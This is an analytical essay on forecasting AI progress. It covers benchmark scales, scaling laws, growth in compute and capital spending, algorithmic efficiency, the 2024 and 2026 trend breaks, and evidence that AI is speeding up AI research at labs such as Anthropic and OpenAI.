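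Replacing a score *y* with *g*(*y*), where *g* is any increasing function, preserves the ranking of models but can change the shape of the trend. If *y* rises in a straight line, *g*(*y*) curves upwards wherever *g* does. Any record that keeps rising can even be turned into a straight line by replacing each score with the date the frontier reached it, but that line would be useless for forecasting.

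A sudden change of slope is harder to remove by changing the unit. If the slope of *y* jumps from 1 to 2 on some date, the slope of *g*(*y*) also doubles on that date, as long as *g* is smooth and its slope isn't zero there. Reports of an abrupt speed-up, such as the one in the ECI, therefore depend less on the unit than reports of gradual acceleration do. But a few dozen scattered points are often not enough to distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one.

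### Is any unit the right one?

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. A slight rise in a score might reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If so, the scores can't settle whether AI is accelerating or what return developers get from larger models, because answering either question requires equal differences in score to mean equal differences in ability. Lewis adds that tests of human ability have the same problem.

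There is a good reason to prefer log-odds for chess. If the logistic formula holds for games between any two versions, each year's program would beat the previous year's 73% of the time, so equal steps would have a practical meaning. AI benchmarks have no direct equivalent of this win rate, because models answer questions instead of playing each other. The ECI's logistic curve is a convenient assumption, and another S-shaped curve with different spacing could fit the scores about as well.

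Kwa defends the time horizon by saying that it turns a benchmark score into an intuitive comparison with people. Hours of skilled work mean something outside the test, since employers pay for them and projects have deadlines. This is an advantage, but it doesn't settle whether progress is steady. METR's trend is steady only in the logarithm of hours, and in hours it is accelerating. Doubling the time horizon also doesn't double an AI's usefulness. Kwa points out that even if a better model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

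Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis weakens the case for reading METR's time horizons as hours. They estimated each model's ability without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, more closely than the reanalysis's own new time horizons. METR's chart may therefore work better as a general ability scale, like the ECI, than as a measure of how long a task each model can do. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly beyond the tasks METR had then. Going from 30-hour tasks to 300-hour ones could be much easier or much harder than going from three hours to 30.

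There is still reason to extrapolate in hours. METR doesn't use a model's release date to calculate its horizon, so the method didn't force the horizons to form a straight line over time. They did so for six years, and that is a fact about AI progress even if another scale would have given a different shape. Hours also let forecasters state a threshold before any model reaches it. A forecaster can ask when AI will complete tasks that take people a month, but can't tell what ECI score a model would need to do so without first linking the index to tasks of known length.

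## What pushes the trend up, and how long it can continue

AI models have improved because developers used more compute and data, employed more researchers and found better methods. A trend plotted over time is a good guide to future progress only while these inputs keep growing as they have. Moore's law also depended on a research workforce that grew 18-fold.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's pretraining loss to its size, its data and the compute used to train it. The best-known early example comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They found that when neither the size of a model nor the amount of text held it back, its loss was roughly

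*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05,

where *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute and *C*₀ a constant.

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Each further 11% cut takes another tenfold increase, so steady gains need exponentially growing compute. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much. If compute grows fivefold every year, the loss falls by about 8% every year, and a chart against dates shows steady progress. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute each year, the first addition, which doubles the total, would cut the loss by 3.4%, and the tenth would cut it by less than 0.5%.

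Training takes about six calculations per parameter (a weight that training adjusts) for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained with about the same compute on much less text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an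 essay from February 2026, suggests that the mistake went uncorrected for two years because it mattered little in small training runs and was expensive to detect. The 2020 formula described how models improved with scale under one training method, and a better method gave better results for the same compute.

A scaling law predicts only loss, which doesn't reflect what a model gains from training after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

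### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates how fast many of the inputs to AI are growing. The table lists them from fastest to slowest, together with the cash that pays for much of the construction:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× |
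| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | 1.7× |
| Operating cash flow of the same five companies | 1.23× |

The compute used for training can't forever grow faster than the supply of chips and the money to buy them. It can for several years, though, if the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had only 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them.

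If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly if spending levels off, because chips would still improve and a constant budget would still add new ones to those already running.

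Longer training runs have also increased training compute, but that source of growth may end sooner. Runs for frontier models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and longer training has supplied roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Instead of training for longer than that, a developer would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If everything else stayed the same, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

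### Who pays

The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion, but its free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

In June, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Some had already turned to outside investors. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and Amazon sold bonds. By late October, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

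A profitable company can keep building while its free cash flow is negative, but construction then depends on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a data centre. For now they seem willing to provide the money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

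### Power, chips and data until 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each input could support by the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electric power set the tightest limit, followed by the supply of advanced chips. The estimate for data was the least certain, since nobody knew how much models could learn from images, video and text written by other models. If text should grow in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, a run with 10,000 times the compute needs about 100 times as much text.

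The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in the spring of 2029, or late that year if it grows fourfold. So the study supports several more years of growth but gives no reason to extend the trend far into the 2030s.

Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site has overtaken it by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months. Sites that draw a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, take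 about two years to build, so most of the largest sites of 2028 should already be under construction.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI chips worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power consumption. In November 2026, Epoch AI still judged that growth in training compute, costs and power appeared set to continue through 2030. This describes what is likely under present plans and assumes that investors will keep paying.

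### Getting more from the same compute

Developers also find ways to reach the same result with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Common estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. If that is right and training compute grows fivefold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to 15-fold annual growth in compute, and better methods account for about 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

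The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 published results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term that let the same compute count for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year.

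*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient every year. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work on falling prices came up earlier, found a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running a finished model, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The cost of running a model can fall quickly even if training becomes no more efficient, so this last figure doesn't necessarily confirm the other two.

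The essay's main objection to the eight-month figure is that some methods help large models more than small ones. Around 2018, developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which almost all language models now use. Suppose a transformer needs a tenth of the compute of an LSTM at 2018 scale and a hundredth at 2025 scale. A developer who switched in 2018 and then only built larger transformers would appear to have become ten times more efficient by 2025 without any new ideas.

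Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the connections between them can become a bottleneck, and the share of their capacity in use can fall from 60% to 40%. Engineers who bring it back to 60% make training 1.5 times as efficient, but an estimate that already assumed 60% use of the new chips would count that gain twice. Such gains also have a ceiling, because no one can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. The essay estimates that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since the transformer arrived, or about 30% a year. The author admits to never having trained language models, so this should count as an outsider's reading of the research.

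Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a more direct measurement. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record comes with a full description of the method. Comparing the records with GPT-2, Gundlach finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or 30-fold in total. Better data, and better use of it, would raise the total to about 300-fold and the yearly rate to 2.2, though the details of GPT-2's training are uncertain. Some of the winning tricks probably don't work on large models, but a contest this small also can't show gains that appear only at scale.

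Better data is also the largest estimated factor in an example in the essay. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy could match its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's rough estimate is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of six, better learning methods five, engineering two and a half, and better data eight.

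The dispute matters for forecasts because a simple projection treats compute and methods as independent, which implies that methods would keep improving threefold a year after compute stopped growing. If part of that gain comes from applying old ideas at larger scale, that part would stop too.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped write the 2020 scaling laws, wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some had used far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. He also expects that AI systems doing research on algorithms could speed up progress even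 if training runs hardly grow.

The limit he gave is a fifth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, from the previous year. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that the word "most" means the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have used more. Nesov guesses that several versions of Claude Opus fell below the limit, possibly including Opus 5. If Opus 5 did, it scored more than eleven points above GPT-5 on the ECI with less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

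The disclosure also weakens the estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year. Companies usually keep these figures secret, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The estimate could be accurate for the largest training runs but of little use for judging the models that most people use.

McCandlish was describing single training runs, but developers also use compute to find out which methods work. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. Some of that money goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments, and those experiments may have produced the methods that made the final runs so cheap. McCandlish still considers compute an important basis for AI research. The disclosure is good evidence that a better model doesn't always need a larger run, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have made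 the same progress with a fixed supply of chips.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments drive better methods. In their model the time horizon, *Y*, depends on training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

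d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. So if training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's compute, *A* and *C* both grow in proportion to the total. The time horizon and total compute have both grown at roughly constant rates, which implies that *F* is a power law, and so

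growth rate of the horizon = constant × growth rate of compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

The model holds only if the horizon follows a power law in compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. Over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute. On average, ten times the compute made the horizon almost three times as long. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because the Llama models were all trained on the same amount of text. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited because it covers only two families.

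They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under this forecast, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks takes seven years longer than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer because the 80% horizon is currently shorter than the 50% horizon, so more of its remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening suggests, week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

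Part of this forecast is already out of date. According to accounts of METR's November 2026 update, leading models now complete tasks that take people about a week. A working month is two doublings away, so even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, models would reach month-long tasks around the start of 2028, before the projected slowdown had much effect. The slowdown matters more for year-long tasks and for work that needs high reliability.

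Recent history also fits the proportional rule poorly. METR's time horizon has been doubling faster since 2023, yet growth in the computing power of newly sold chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year afterwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. AI systems that do research are one possible cause of faster progress, but Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute alone limits research, so these systems can't speed it up without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If staff numbers keep growing as before, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

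### What longer tasks cost

Running a model also takes compute, and time horizons may have grown partly because models use much more of it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, notes that between GPT-2 and the models of 2025, parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens a model writes per task grew about 100,000-fold. Better methods offset some of this growth. But if the cost of a task rises faster than its length, the newest models become less and less competitive with people on cost. Ord compares such models to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible at almost any price.

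Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the limit of the model's time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. The figures come from a METR chart of how each model's horizon rises as it is allowed to spend more on each task. At the cheapest point on each curve, the hourly cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. It was far higher near the top of the curves. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time.

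Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The chart covers few models, and METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from o1's prices, which were unusually high. Ord also compared cost with task length but did not plot cost against release dates.

Another problem is that the chart shows the most a model may spend on one task, which can be far more than a typical task costs. To have a two-hour horizon, a model must also succeed at some tasks of four hours or more, and the limit has to be high enough for those, so dividing it by two hours overstates the cost of ordinary two-hour work. Based on METR's records of tokens used and list prices, GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost about $1.29, or roughly 1% of what the engineer would charge. For successive models, the cost of successful runs on tasks near the horizon has stayed at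 around 3% of the human cost. These figures leave out failed attempts, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that rising costs explain much of the trend.

Prices also fall after a model's release. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that Ord's comparison misses how cheap the same ability later becomes, because every model in it was new and among the best of its time. Prices fall partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the slowest rate, an agent that cost $350 an hour would cost about $39 an hour after one year and about $4 after two.

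Falling prices would not remove the gap that worries Ord if frontier costs really were rising exponentially. If each year the hourly cost of the newest models tripled and the price of any fixed ability fell ninefold, each year's frontier models would take half a year longer to become affordable than the previous year's. Affordable models would still improve, but if the frontier's horizon doubled every seven months, theirs would double every ten and a half.

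Developers are also getting more work from the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

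## Why the rate of progress changes

AI began to improve faster on several measures of ability in 2024, when developers started to train reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also been falling much faster since early 2026, though people dispute why. One proposed cause is that AI now speeds up AI research, and if so, the pace could keep rising.

### The trend break of 2024

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, according to Epoch AI. In June 2024 the best score was 130.0, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a forecaster who assumed 6 points a year would have predicted about 142 for June 2026. OpenAI's o1 passed that level in December 2024, and the record in June 2026 was 162.5.

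Progress also seems to have sped up among models without reasoning training. Their top score rose by 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Measurement error may explain part of the slow early rise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 extends five points below its score. Even so, it is somewhat uncertain how much of the break in the trend came from reasoning training alone.

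A new method can steepen a trend for a while, as well as raise its level, if developers start by using very little of it. Suppose reinforcement learning's share of a company's training compute rises from 1% to 50% over two years, while the total grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 35-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the total for much longer.

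If most of the extra speed came from this kind of catching up, progress should later fall back towards its old rate. AI would stay ahead of the old trend line but stop pulling away from it. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suggests the share is now very high and may be impossible to double again.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tests whether progress really sped up by comparing how well different curves forecast four measures of ability:

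- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI made from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index made from WeirdML, a test in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems

The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Five others allowed different kinds of acceleration, including a bend at whichever date best fit the data. The eighth used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

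Epoch AI ranked the curves by how well they forecast later data that they had not been fitted to. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors over the next six months. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time, until it reached the end of the record. It also reran the comparison with single data points left out, to see whether the top-ranked curve depended on any one of them.

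On the first three measures, the pair of lines forecast best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that keep accelerating did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate precisely. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because a pair of straight lines implies that progress changed speed once, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that it is still getting faster.

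The pair of lines also relies on hindsight. Nobody outside the companies could have divided models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones in early 2024, before the first reasoning model was on sale. Even with hindsight, the division is unclear because, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and gave them more compute for each answer. The comparison can't show which change mattered most.

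A single straight line gave the best forecasts of progress on WeirdML, with no sign of acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected.

The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, so they are not three independent confirmations. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply in both fields, and progress may not have sped up at all on work that a computer can't easily check. Epoch AI would like to add other subjects, but few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

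### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It had tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance.

METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a model gives to the correct next token improves by an average of about 2% a year at the slow rate and about 17% a year at the fast rate. The loss falls more in nine months on the steep line than it does between 2022 and February 2026 on the shallow one.

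Scaling laws don't predict this. With steadily growing compute, the yearly drop in loss should slowly get smaller.

Thirteen models is a small sample for a fit that estimates a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. METR estimates a speed-up of between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

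There are doubts about the measurements too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

Another worry is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so later models would look worse than they are. That could make the line before 2026 too flat and exaggerate the break. It would not explain why the loss fell so quickly afterwards, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

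### Faster research or a backlog?

OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained, hardly improved for almost three years. According to Mowshowitz, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models began to improve with GPT-5.3 and kept improving through GPT-6.2, and an unreleased OpenAI model is better still. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, reached about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in April 2026. So OpenAI could make a better base model in early 2025, but its main models did not use one as good for the next year.

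gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that the break is mostly a backlog. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to increase the scale of pretraining over those two years. It then solved the problem, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and used computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave room for a few larger training runs, especially if they overlapped.

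gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, only that it is the explanation other accounts have to beat. It has the advantage of using events that people already knew about. It also changes the forecast. Between 2022 and November 2026, METR's two lines fall by about 0.2 in total, or roughly 0.045 a year. If the recent fall makes up for lost time, that average is a better guide to the future than either slope. It is twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one.

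Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, offers a partial check. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different texts, so their losses are not directly comparable.

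This supports gw's explanation of why OpenAI's break is so large. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic also sped up, so some of the change may have a cause that the companies share.

### Why test scores did not jump too

The ECI trend shows no break in early 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July 2026, a rise of 13.5 points a year. That is almost exactly the pace of the previous year and a half, even though OpenAI's base models had started to improve several times as fast as before.

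Before 2026 the mismatch was in the opposite direction, and someone who followed only OpenAI's loss would have missed almost all of the progress. GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher than the original GPT-4, even though their base models were about equally good at predicting text.

o3 scores 18 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4o, more than a year of progress at the recent pace, although both come from a period when OpenAI's base models barely changed. The likely reason is reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write out its own long solutions, notice mistakes and start again, but need not make the base model better at predicting other people's text. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased ability but hardly changed loss.

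METR researchers proposed a similar explanation for 2026 in a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and that OpenAI's models have varied in the balance between this skill and prediction. The ECI and METR's capability index let models write at length, so scores on either index depend on both skills.

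If that is right, a steady ECI in 2026 implies that the contribution from reasoning grew more slowly just as the base models began to improve. That would fit if the easiest gains from reinforcement learning have already been made. But the ECI may just respond weakly to a fall in loss, since nobody has established how many points a given fall should add.

### When AI does the research

If AI systems can find better ways to train AI, each improvement produces systems that are better at AI research and might find the next improvement sooner. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last.

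Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition. In a simplified version of their model, *A* is again the efficiency of training methods, the number of people and chips stays fixed, and

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *A*^*s*.

As before, *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The new exponent, *s*, measures how much better models add to research. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

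growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*s*−*β*).

If *s* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If *s* is smaller, growth slows unless people add researchers or chips, as the chip industry did for decades.

Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take 1.5 times as much research. If the better models that result speed up research by a factor of 1.3, the next doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If they speed it up by a factor of 1.8, each doubling takes 17% less time than the one before. In that case, if the first doubling takes a year, an infinite number of doublings fits into six years.

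The AI Futures Project's forecasting model involves the same arithmetic. With its setting at 0.92, each doubling of the time horizon takes 8% less time than the one before. If the next doubling took four months, infinitely many doublings would occur within 50 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so at some point either *s* would fall or *β* would rise.

Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways in which *s* could fall. AI might do most research tasks well but lack the judgement to choose good projects, so people would remain the bottleneck. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, so ten times as many ideas would help little without more chips to test them. High-quality data could also run short. Finally, AI might become very good at raising scores on AI research tasks without getting much better at other work.

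Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. With ECI rising 14 points a year, productivity would grow about sevenfold a year at 15% per point, but about 3.3-fold at 9%. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see signs that the 9% is rising, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

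### How much research agents do

Companies have published several measures of what AI contributes to their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company also says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. An eightfold increase in code probably means a much smaller increase in research, since the extra code may be less valuable and people still have to decide what to build.

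OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

These averages depend on which tasks people choose to give agents. The success rate will understate the improvement if researchers learn to give agents harder tasks, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the tasks that agents fail.

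Agents' uneven ability also limits how much they speed up research as a whole. If agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.85 times as fast. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work instantly.

Agents still do better on short tasks than long ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal data with task lengths projected from benchmark scores. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents had an 80% success rate on research tasks of only about 12 minutes, while the projection for September was nearly 27 hours. This task length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. A feedback loop depends on agents doing this kind of work, so benchmark scores alone are likely to overstate the loop's strength.

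### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staff numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers.

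METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the growth rate of this index rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

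When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimates AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The reasoning behind the 80% figure is redacted, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

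Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement in methods is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling it without more chips for experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

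Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, after allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. The present figure might be closer to ten because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models give about a twelvefold gain.

This reasoning magnifies any error in its starting point. If methods and compute contribute equally and progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, methods have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the labour required is about 3.2 times the old amount instead of nine times. The staff's estimate seems to support the higher figure, but people often misjudge how much a tool has sped them up.

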